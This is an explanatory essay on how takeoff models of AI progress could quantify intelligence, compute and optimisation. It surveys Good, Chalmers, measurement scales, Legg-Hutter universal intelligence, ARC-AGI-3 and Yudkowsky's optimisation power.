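# How to measure intelligence, computing power and optimisation in models of AI takeoff

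## What does a takeoff model need to measure?

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nobody knows how long it would last. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts a takeoff of minutes, hours or days as fast and one of months or years as moderate, and argues that a fast or moderate one is highly likely. Thorstad (2024) reports those definitions in *Against the singularity hypothesis* but rejects the argument, saying that nobody has given good evidence for such growth. The speed matters for safety. Ord (2026) warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that AI that helps to build better AI could outpace safety research and society's ability to understand and respond.

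Takeoff models are equations or simulations used to forecast the speed of AI takeoff. They describe how AI capability (what AI systems can do) and the resources that go into AI research affect each other. Both have to be expressed as numbers, and it is far from obvious what those numbers should measure, especially for capability.

### Good's argument

The idea that AI progress could feed on itself goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good (1962) had already sketched the same loop, in which people start with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a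 small lizard, work up to a baby Newton, teach it how it is built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.

An intelligence explosion requires the step to repeat, with each machine building the next, and the result depends on how large the steps are. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the crucial assumption the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the designer who began the series. Chalmers's example of how the thesis could fail is a series in which the gains shrink from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on. If they keep halving, no machine is ever more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first designer.

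Chalmers finds the thesis plausible and gives Turing as an example. On this view, Turing's design abilities were only somewhat greater than an average person's, yet he designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this example comes from a single moment early in the history of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. It cannot show that gains would stay proportionate over many generations.

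Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates the same question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Whether the reaction kept growing depended on the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. Below 1, the reaction levels off. In the Chicago pile the number reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky wants the equivalent number for AI, which is how much further improvement each improvement leads to. Enrico Fermi, who ran the experiment, could calculate in advance roughly where the threshold lay, because physicists understood neutrons and could count them. Intelligence has no such unit, so "10 per cent more intelligent" does not yet have a definite meaning.

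### The three parts of a model

To quantify Good's loop, a modeller needs a level of capability, the resources that raise it, and a rule for how capability feeds back into research. In Bostrom's version, as Thorstad sets it out, the rate at which intelligence changes equals the design effort that goes into improving AI, weighted by its quality, divided by the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Both the rate and the divisor depend on the unit of intelligence, so the formula cannot yield a number until the modeller chooses that unit.

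The usual evidence about capability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as programming problems scored by the share a system solves. Scores are easy to collect and compare, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance on pre-release tests often seems to overstate how useful a system is in practice.

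The resources are mainly people and computing power, and AI development uses computing power both to train models and to run them. A modern AI model is a network of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Researchers call these strengths weights or parameters. In training, an algorithm repeatedly passes examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Running the trained model means giving it an input and having it compute an output. The model does all its work this way, including any work on the next model.

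The amount of computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Computing speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of such operations per second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the pair to a stock and a flow. Litres and litres per second differ in the same way. A machine that performs a quadrillion operations per second (a petaFLOP/s) performs 86,400 quadrillion in a day.

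*ScAn-Bench* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that passing one token (a word or a piece of one) through a language model takes about 2 FLOP per weight, while training on that token takes about 6, because the algorithm also has to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about a week on 10,000 chips that each manage a petaFLOP/s. The same chips could then run the finished model at 50 million tokens per second. Real chips fall well short of both figures because they seldom work at full speed. Still, the proportion between training and running compute explains much of the interest in feedback, since the hardware that trains a capable model can afterwards run it as a very large workforce.

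Finally, a takeoff model needs a feedback rule. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic loop in which human researchers and AI systems find better algorithms, those algorithms and training compute together raise capability, and more capable AI finds further algorithms. The paper defines the strength of each link as its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 per cent. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop gives the strength of the whole loop. The paper then adds the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is often negative because good ideas become harder to find. If the total exceeds 1, progress keeps speeding up even with the number of people and chips held fixed. If it is below 1, progress slows unless somebody adds more people or chips.

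An AI system could therefore design AI better than any human without setting off an intelligence explosion, if ideas run short quickly enough or if the loop has to wait for computing power or data. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong. Fast progress also doesn't show that an explosion has begun. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), more computing power or more researchers can make capability grow faster without pushing the system past the threshold where the feedback sustains itself.

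### Order, differences and multiples

The last few paragraphs, from Chalmers's 10 per cent to the elasticities, all assume that percentages of the measured quantity make sense, but on many scales they do not. In the standard account, *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry.

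An ordinal scale gives only order. In Stevens's example, the hardness of minerals, a higher number means a harder mineral, and any renumbering that keeps the order works equally well. On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps are equal in Fahrenheit too. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50. A ratio scale, such as length or duration, has a true zero, so "twice as much" holds in any unit. The only conversion that preserves these ratios is multiplication by a constant, as from inches to centimetres.

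Stevens concluded from this that researchers should use only statistics that come out the same on every equally legitimate version of the scale, and *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates his rule. Thorstad distinguishes absolute growth, in which going from 1 to 2 counts as the same increase as going from 2 to 3, from relative growth, in which it counts as the same increase as going from 2 to 4. Under Stevens's rule, claims about absolute growth need at least an interval scale, and claims about relative growth, which is what people mean by "exponential", need a ratio scale.

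A FLOP count is on a ratio scale, because zero operations is a true zero. Intelligence is harder to put on such a scale. Stevens classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales that try to approximate interval scales, and the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* takes a similar view of AI benchmarks.

### One history on two scales

How much this matters shows up in a small example. Ord writes the common form of takeoff equation as dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is capability, t is time, k is a constant, and the exponent r sets how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. With r = 1, growth is exponential. With r below 1 it is slower than that, and with r above 1 the curve goes to infinity at a definite date. (Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity; the equation would stop fitting first.)

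If k = 1 and r = 2, then dA/dt = A², and starting from A = 1 at t = 0 gives A = 1/(1 − t). If t is measured in decades, capability doubles in the first five years, reaches ten times its starting level after nine years, reaches a hundred times that level about eleven months later, and becomes infinite at ten years.

If we measure the same history with a different number, C = −1/A, substituting the solution gives C = t − 1, a straight line.

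| Time t | Capability as A | Capability as C = −1/A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −0.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | −0.01 |
| 1 | infinite | 0 |

Systems that rank higher on A also rank higher on C. If we know only the order of AI systems, the two columns are equally good, and we can't say whether capability grew explosively or steadily. Chalmers concedes that for almost any measure on which Good's argument succeeds, there is a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithm, on which it fails. He proposes admitting only measures that fit our intuitive sense of intelligence, which helps only so far as that sense covers machines well beyond us. An interval scale would settle the question because it allows only changes of unit and zero point, and the curve for A still goes to infinity at t = 1 if we multiply A by five or add a hundred to it.

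By contrast, the date when a system first does a given task is a fact about the world and does not depend on the units used to measure capability. Suppose that designing a better computer chip unaided takes a capability of A = 10. The same threshold is C = −0.1 on the other scale, and AI crosses it at t = 0.9 in either column.

Forecasting dates is different, because a forecaster has to extend a curve. Suppose three people at t = 0.5 have seen only the first two rows of the table and want to predict when A will reach 10. The first assumes that A will keep rising by equal amounts, and predicts t = 4.5. The second assumes that A will keep doubling at equal intervals, and predicts about t = 1.7. The third extends C in a straight line and predicts t = 0.9, which is correct only because C happens to follow a straight line in this history.

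Forecasters face this choice in practice. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses, among other measures, the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, here 50 per cent. It looks for a trend in the logarithm of that length, because the logarithm is roughly linear over time. This is a reasonable way to look for a change of pace, but "no acceleration" in the logarithm would mean steady exponential growth in the hours themselves.

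Some results don't depend on the scale used to measure capability. In the loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms increase capability, which leads to further research. Stretching the capability scale makes the first link stronger and the second weaker in exact proportion, so their product stays the same. But the product can be wrong if a modeller takes the two links from studies that used different scales.

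### What a usable quantity must do

The main quantity in a takeoff model must be one that researchers can measure now. It must also stay meaningful at levels far above today's and be connected to research output, because the feedback happens through research.

Takeoff by definition passes through levels of capability that no system has yet reached, so a model of it needs measures that are observable and that still work at those levels. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as the efficient pursuit of goals across many domains, but suggests that it may be wiser to reason about an intelligence explosion using quantities we can observe. Benchmark scores are observable, but they tend to stop being informative as systems improve. A score cannot pass 100 per cent, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading benchmarks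 often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too near the top for anyone to tell them apart.

The link to research is the easiest requirement to miss, because a quantity can be measurable and open-ended without it. Thorstad's example is the number of transistors on the best chips, which rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion, computers became about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, but it is hard to say what that would mean or what it would predict about their ability to design AI. Chalmers suggests looking for the link directly. A takeoff model doesn't need to measure general intelligence if it can track some capacity, such as programming ability, that brings with it the ability to build systems with still more of that capacity.

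The demands can conflict. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers several indicators of progress in automated coding and gives the most weight to uplift, which is how much AI speeds up coding work. It does so partly because it is clearer what level of uplift would mark the milestone it wants to date, though it grants that the time horizon is easier to measure.

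## Why is there no single definition of intelligence?

Definitions of intelligence mostly agree in outline, but turning that outline into a number requires deciding how much each task counts and whether to credit a system for what it can already do or for how fast it learns. Reasonable people decide these things differently, and their decisions can change which of two systems ranks as more intelligent.

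*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contains about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defined intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems, while the psychologist Edwin Boring defined it as whatever intelligence tests measure. Some of the AI researchers stress finding good solutions quickly or with limited resources, which comes close to treating intelligence as efficient optimisation. Legg and Hutter found that several definitions share certain features: intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent copes when goals and environments change. They condensed these features into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..."

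Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't mention learning, reasoning or memory, but they regard these as implied, because an agent that lacked them would do badly in many environments. The definition also doesn't mention people, unlike IQ, which ranks a person within a population whose average is set at 100. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that such a ranking suits machines badly, because some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the population changes as technology advances. An AI system could keep an IQ of 100 throughout a takeoff if the other systems improved as fast as it did.

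### A score over every possible task

*Universal Intelligence* turns the sentence into a formula. It describes an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. In chess, the action is a move, the observation is the board after the opponent's reply, and the reward comes with a win. The agent's score is

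Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that simulates it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit of complexity. Σ adds up the weighted rewards over every environment that a computer could simulate.

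There are infinitely many of these environments, so they can't all have the same weight and still add up to a finite score. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test includes the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. We call 10 the intelligent answer because a simpler rule produces it, and Legg and Hutter want a measure on which preferring simpler rules raises the score on average.

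A toy case with two agents and three environments shows how the formula works. One agent is a simple learner that tries actions and repeats whatever patterns earn a reward. The other is a chess computer that plays perfectly and acts at random in everything else. In the first environment, one of two buttons always pays. In the second, the agent has to alternate between the buttons. The third is chess. (The program lengths are unrealistically short, to keep the numbers readable.)

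| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess computer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button pays | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Alternating buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.34 | 0.20 |

The learner gets the higher score even though it loses every game of chess, as Legg and Hutter intend. They conclude that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess and nothing else, would have very low universal intelligence, below that of a very basic learning program. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It considers every environment consistent with what it has observed, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build AIXI, because no computer can perform the calculation it requires.

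### Who chooses the weights?

The score itself cannot be computed either. To establish an environment's complexity, we would have to check that no shorter program simulates it, which means running all the shorter programs. Some of them never stop, and there is no general method for identifying which ones.

Legg and Hutter accept that nobody can fully check intelligence as they define it. They compare it to randomness, whose mathematical definition has the same limitation. In practice, people test a sequence for many kinds of pattern and call it random if they find none. If randomness meant passing those tests, somebody could construct a perfectly regular sequence that counted as random. I think this is a good defence of their definition, and it applies to AI benchmarks too, since developers can train a system to pass any fixed set of tests.

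The other, more serious obstacle is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. The formula therefore needs a reference machine, a particular idealised computer that runs the programs. Suppose we rescore the toy case on a machine that has chess built in, so that the chess program takes 1 bit and the two button programs take 4 and 5. The weights become 1/2 for chess and 1/16 and 1/32 for the buttons. The learner now scores 0.08 and the chess computer 0.55.

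Mathematicians who work with program length usually don't worry much about the choice of machine. Any general-purpose machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching machines changes every length by at most the length of the translator. If a string's shortest program is a billion bits long, a 100-bit translator hardly matters. But in Legg and Hutter's formula the length is an exponent, so a difference of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

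Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, shows that the choice of reference machine can make the measure depend almost entirely on one environment. For any environment, it is possible to build a reference machine on which the one-digit program "1" simulates that environment and every other working program begins with at least ten zeros. The chosen environment then has a weight of one half, and all the others together have less than a thousandth. An agent's "universal" intelligence on this machine is practically half its reward in the chosen environment.

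Hibbard proves that weighting all environments equally also fails, at least in a finite version of the model. If no environment ever returns to an earlier state, and all environments of the same size have the same weight, every agent gets exactly the same score. This is because for each environment that rewards an action, there is another that is identical up to that point and punishes it. The differences between agents' scores therefore come entirely from the weights, so some choice of weights is unavoidable.

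Hutter himself later took the objection further in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). The paper constructs a reference machine that gives great weight to an environment where the agent never earns any reward again once it departs from one particular policy. An AIXI that uses this machine sticks to the policy, however foolish, unless it expects almost no reward from it. Its score on an ordinary machine can then be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Conversely, any policy that a computer could carry out, including doing nothing, scores almost as high as any agent can on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective".

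These machines are obviously contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. We could require that the translator between our machine and some accepted machine be short, but then somebody has to choose the accepted machine.

### What the measure is still good for

The objection shows that some machines give absurd rankings, but it leaves open whether the rankings from sensible machines differ much. Legg and Veness (2011) tried one such machine in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, using a tiny programming language with eight symbols. They generated thousands of random programs and let each agent interact with the environments that the programs produced. They discarded programs that ran for too long. Short programs turn up more often in random sampling, so they could take a plain average of the rewards,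 which already includes the weighting, without computing any complexities.

They tested six agents, ranging from one that acts at random to a practical approximation of AIXI. With 100,000 steps in each environment, the agents ranked in the order they had expected. The order also stayed the same after small changes to the machine, such as a different number of symbols on its tape. Letting the approximation of AIXI search further ahead consistently raised its score. With fewer steps, the approximation no longer scored highest because it learns slowly, but the other agents kept their order.

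The experiment shows that a working test of this kind is possible. It is much weaker evidence about the reference machine, since Legg and Veness tried only one language and acknowledge that this gives a single data point. They also note that a language built around lists would favour agents good with lists, and one built around logical rules would favour agents good at logic.

Universal intelligence has a further problem as a measure of takeoff, even with a sensible machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the whole score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Running a research programme is presumably one of the complex ones, so AI could go from matching one researcher to outperforming a whole field while its score changed by only a tiny amount.

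That may be why the most recent use of the measure involves no scores. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind report, co-written by Legg and Hutter, on how AI might develop beyond human level. It places artificial general intelligence (AGI), artificial superintelligence (ASI) and AIXI on one continuum of Legg-Hutter intelligence, but describes its use of the score as "not literal". The formula gives the continuum a direction and an upper limit, but the report does not measure the distances along it. Instead, it describes its thresholds in human terms. AGI is roughly the median person's level on most cognitive tasks. ASI should at least reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

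### Learning and knowing

Genewein and colleagues also remark that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with the method that produces a language model, not with the finished model. The AI researcher François Chollet bases his definition of intelligence on that distinction. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old. Skill is only the output of this process, and a system with enough built-in knowledge or practice can become highly skilled at almost anything without being able to generalise.

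Suppose two programs play chess equally well, one after a hundred games and the other after a hundred million. They would score the same on a test of skill, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow, quoted in Legg and Hutter's collection, expressed a similar idea earlier when he called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity". The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything we ordinarily mean by the word.

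Current skill and learning efficiency both matter for takeoff, at different points. If an AI system can do some research today, that research gets done whether the system learned the skill from ten examples or ten billion. Learning efficiency matters when the work reaches problems with few examples, as original research often does.

Chollet's idea led to the ARC-AGI series of benchmarks, which test systems on puzzles they haven't seen before. The first version used small visual puzzles, and according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), AI systems scored below 20 per cent on it until 2024. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with interactive environments similar to simple video games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls and the goal by experiment. The organisers score efficiency as well as success, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026)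 expresses the hope that counting actions will allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) called it the only unsaturated benchmark of its kind. It stayed unsaturated for about eight months. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 per cent of the levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 per cent on one test setup and 70.3 per cent on another.

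The two figures come from the same model run with different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a language model the state of the game and manages its memory. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes both. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories, so that the model can build on previous work. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9 per cent with the adapted one, at a cost of $19,000.

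In the summer, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued that an earlier model did badly because of the official harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's official score as 7.8 per cent and explains that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. ARC Prize replied that a standardised approach, without settings specific to one provider, keeps the comparison fair.

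Both sides have a point, because the two scores measure different things. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. The adapted score seems more relevant to a takeoff model, since a laboratory that uses AI for research will run it in whatever setup works best. Neither score quite matches Chollet's definition. The number of actions measures how much experience a model needs inside a new game, but not the enormous amount of text and practice that went into its training, which his definition also counts. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, calls the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

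### A checklist of human abilities

A different approach starts from human intelligence, the one example of general intelligence that everybody accepts. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses ten broad abilities, such as mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning and working memory. These come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points to a total score, and a score of 100 per cent means AGI.

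GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5's scores were very uneven across abilities. It got all 10 points for mathematics. It got none for storing new long-term memories, because it could not keep learning from its experiences as people do.

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth. This choice doesn't affect the order of the two models, because GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, so no set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. But the size of the improvement, which a takeoff model also needs, depends on the weights. With equal weights the total roughly doubled, while mathematics rose from 4 points to 10 and the retrieval of stored knowledge didn't improve.

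The scale also ends at about the point where takeoff begins. A system that matches an educated adult on everything scores 100 per cent, and so does a far better one. Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that they measure human-level ability and do not directly predict automation. Their definition could help date the start of a takeoff, but it can't describe what follows.

### Can a takeoff argument do without a definition?

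Chalmers thinks that his argument for an intelligence explosion works without a definition of intelligence. It needs only a capacity that can be used to increase itself, as programming ability might, and that correlates with abilities people care about, such as scientific or strategic ability.

The first condition rules out many capacities. Chess ability fails it, because Deep Blue's strength at chess did not help anyone design a better chess computer. Chalmers still needs a scale on which percentages make sense, but such a scale is easier to find for a particular capacity than for intelligence in general.

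The evidence for the second condition is mixed. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, seven of the ten abilities on Hendrycks and colleagues' list improved together, while three didn't change, including long-term memory storage, which scored zero both times. A large gain in mathematics and reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee a gain in everything else.

In a 2011 blog post, *The Betterness Explosion*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that "intelligence" may mean little more than being better at many mental tasks. He argues that we could predict an explosion of "betterness" just as well as an explosion of intelligence, since a better person is better at becoming better. Nobody worries about that, because nobody thinks betterness is a single thing that one great insight could increase. Hanson wants clearer signs that intelligence is such a thing before he takes the fear of an explosion seriously.

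One possible sign of general intelligence is that abilities rise and fall together. Psychologists find this pattern in people and call the common element the general factor, or g. Researchers have looked for something similar across AI benchmarks, although *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the AI debate about general intelligence has largely ignored the psychological work. Abilities can also improve together without a general improvement in intelligence. GPT-4 scored 0 out of 10 for hearing and GPT-5 scored 6, probably because OpenAI had added sound to the training rather than because the model had become more intelligent in general.

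Hanson's objection is strong against the idea that one discovery could suddenly make a machine better at everything, but weaker against Chalmers's version. Even if intelligence is only an average of many separate skills, AI that improves at the skills used in AI research could still speed up the research that improves them further. However, if the skills have no common cause, a modeller who finds rapid growth in programming can't assume equally rapid growth in, say, biology or military strategy, and needs separate evidence for each.

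## Can intelligence be counted as optimisation, in bits?

Yudkowsky thinks so, at least in principle. In two 2008 blog posts, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*, he suggests measuring how small a target a system hits. For example, almost every arrangement of a car's atoms gives something that isn't a vehicle, and most of the arrangements that do give a vehicle are worse than a Toyota Corolla. The Corolla's designers therefore hit a tiny region of the space of possible arrangements. Yudkowsky calls this ability optimisation power. Natural selection has it too, although it has no mind.

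To calculate it, we list the possible outcomes and rank them by the system's own preferences. We then count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one it achieved, including that one, and divide by the total number of outcomes. This share is also the chance that a random pick would do at least as well. Finally, we take the base-two logarithm of the share and drop the minus sign, which gives the score in bits. Every halving of the share adds one bit. With eight possible outcomes, the scores are as follows.

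| Outcome achieved | Share at least as good | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Second-best | 2/8 | 2 bits |
| Third-best | 3/8 | 1.4 bits |
| Fourth-best | 4/8 | 1 bit |
| Worst | 8/8 | 0 bits |

A one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20 bits, because a million is roughly 2²⁰. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because real achievements are far less likely than that to happen by chance. A trillion random rearrangements of the letters in a book would not produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

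Like Legg and Hutter's score, the measure doesn't refer to people. Because it uses only the order of the outcomes, it can in principle compare systems with different goals.

### From optimisation to intelligence

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" excludes single-purpose systems like Deep Blue. He includes "efficient" because a system can hit a very small target by trying everything. Natural selection produced butterflies, which no engineer can yet build, but it took billions of years and an entire planet of organisms. Yudkowsky expects that human engineers would do overwhelmingly better with the same time and number of experiments, so he wants a measure of intelligence on which they score higher.

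Yudkowsky first suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this makes little sense, and that Yudkowsky needed a production function, which is a rule that gives output as a function of several inputs. A farm's harvest, for example, depends on land, labour and fertiliser. How much an extra worker adds depends on how much land there is, so no single ratio, such as tonnes per worker, describes the farm.

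In a third post from 2008, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky conceded that the division was "handwaving" and gave an example where it fails. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both have the same ratio of bits to operations, but the second mind is probably much better designed, because doubling the number of random tries adds only about one bit.

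A ratio also hides how the ranking can depend on the computing budget. Suppose one program scores 40 bits with a trillion operations and 41 with two trillion, while another scores 30 and 80 with the same budgets. The first is better on the small budget and the second on the large one. A production function would show both results, but it would not determine which program is more intelligent. Yudkowsky accepts that there may be only a partial ordering, in which some pairs of minds have no definite rank.

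He also objected to Hanson's proposal. Production functions work best for inputs and outputs that come in interchangeable units, such as tonnes of wheat. Information is hard to count this way because two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. Economists usually get around such problems by using market prices, but those prices are unreliable when the traders who set them have poor judgment.

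Hanson's approach seems more useful for a takeoff model. Such a model has to predict what happens when AI research gets more computing power, more researchers or better algorithms, which grow at different rates. The elasticities that Cunningham and colleagues use describe this kind of relationship, and using them doesn't require judging how intelligent anything is.

### What would have happened anyway

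The bit counts in the table are also less definite than they look, because they depend on how we divide up the possible outcomes. Suppose a courier wants to deliver a parcel on the right day and does. If the possible outcomes are "on time" and "late", the courier scores 1 bit. If we split "late" into seven outcomes, one for each day of the following week, the same delivery scores 3 bits.

The post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several ways to improve the measure, starting with a fix for this problem. The revised measure adds up the outcomes' default probabilities instead of counting the outcomes. An outcome's default probability is its probability if the system does nothing or takes some standard action. Splitting "late" into seven now makes no difference, because the probabilities of the seven parts add up to the original probability. The revised measure also works with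 infinitely many outcomes, where counting is impossible. A score of 2 bits now means that the default chance of doing at least this well was one in four.

The drawback is that somebody has to supply the default probabilities. If nine parcels in ten would have arrived on time without the courier, an on-time delivery counts as only 0.15 bits. It is fairly easy to estimate what happens to parcels without a particular courier, but much harder to say what the world would be like without natural selection. Alex Altair (2012), in *Mathematical measures of optimization power*, asks what the absence of an optimiser means. Its matter could be missing, or present but inactive, or the optimiser could never have existed, and each version gives different probabilities.

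A commenter on Altair's post suggested a baseline in which the system's output is replaced with random noise. For an AI that acts only through a network cable, the baseline would be every signal it could have sent, all equally likely. This separates skill from physical strength, so a person paralysed by damage outside the brain wouldn't score lower for being unable to lift an arm. Altair replied that random output can be very destructive. A car whose controls move at random hits things, so a parked car with no driver would seem skilfully optimised by comparison.

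Ranking outcomes raises a similar difficulty, because we have to know what the system wants. Suppose 30 coin tosses give a random-looking sequence. If a mind wanted exactly that sequence, it exerted 30 bits of optimisation power, and we could invent such a mind for any sequence. Yudkowsky guards against this by crediting a system with a goal only if doing so shortens our whole description of events. Here it doesn't, because stating which sequence the mind wanted takes 30 bits.

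Yudkowsky says plainly that nobody can calculate exact optimisation power outside small, formal problems. He treats it as an ideal for more practical measures to approximate. (METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has proposed measuring optimisation ability in dollars.)

### Rare is not the same as difficult or valuable

A commenter called Toby asked Yudkowsky to compare two tasks. The first is to output ten million binary digits that are all the same, and the second is to output ten million that form a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible sequences satisfy the first condition, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more sequences make a pleasant song, so the second task scores lower. But composing a song is much harder than the first task, which takes only a few lines of code.

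Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because we immediately think of the short program. He argued that a system that could only guess, and learn whether each guess was right, would find it harder than the song. He is correct, and his example shows that the bits describe only the target, although difficulty also depends on whether the problem has a structure that a solver can exploit. Many problems in AI research have some structure, so the number of bits a discovery represents is a poor guide to how much work it would take.

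The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, objects that the measure also does not capture how good a solution is. He sees no reason to fear an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. Conversely, Yudkowsky imagines a single switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. If both positions are equally likely beforehand, setting the switch correctly counts as only one bit of optimisation.

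One reply to Armstrong was that this is a fact about the problem, not a fault in the measure. If half of all possible solutions are 99 per cent as good as the best one, another hundred bits of optimisation can add very little. I think this reply successfully defends the definition, but it doesn't help a takeoff modeller, who needs to know how much an AI system's work improves the next system. The number of bits needed for a given improvement differs from problem to problem, so the modeller would have to measure the improvement separately.

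### Repairs that use utility

The obvious remedy is to include how strongly the system prefers one outcome to another. Economists do this with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the system always chooses the gamble with the highest average number. These numbers form an interval scale, so multiplying them all by five, or adding three to each, doesn't change the preferences they describe.

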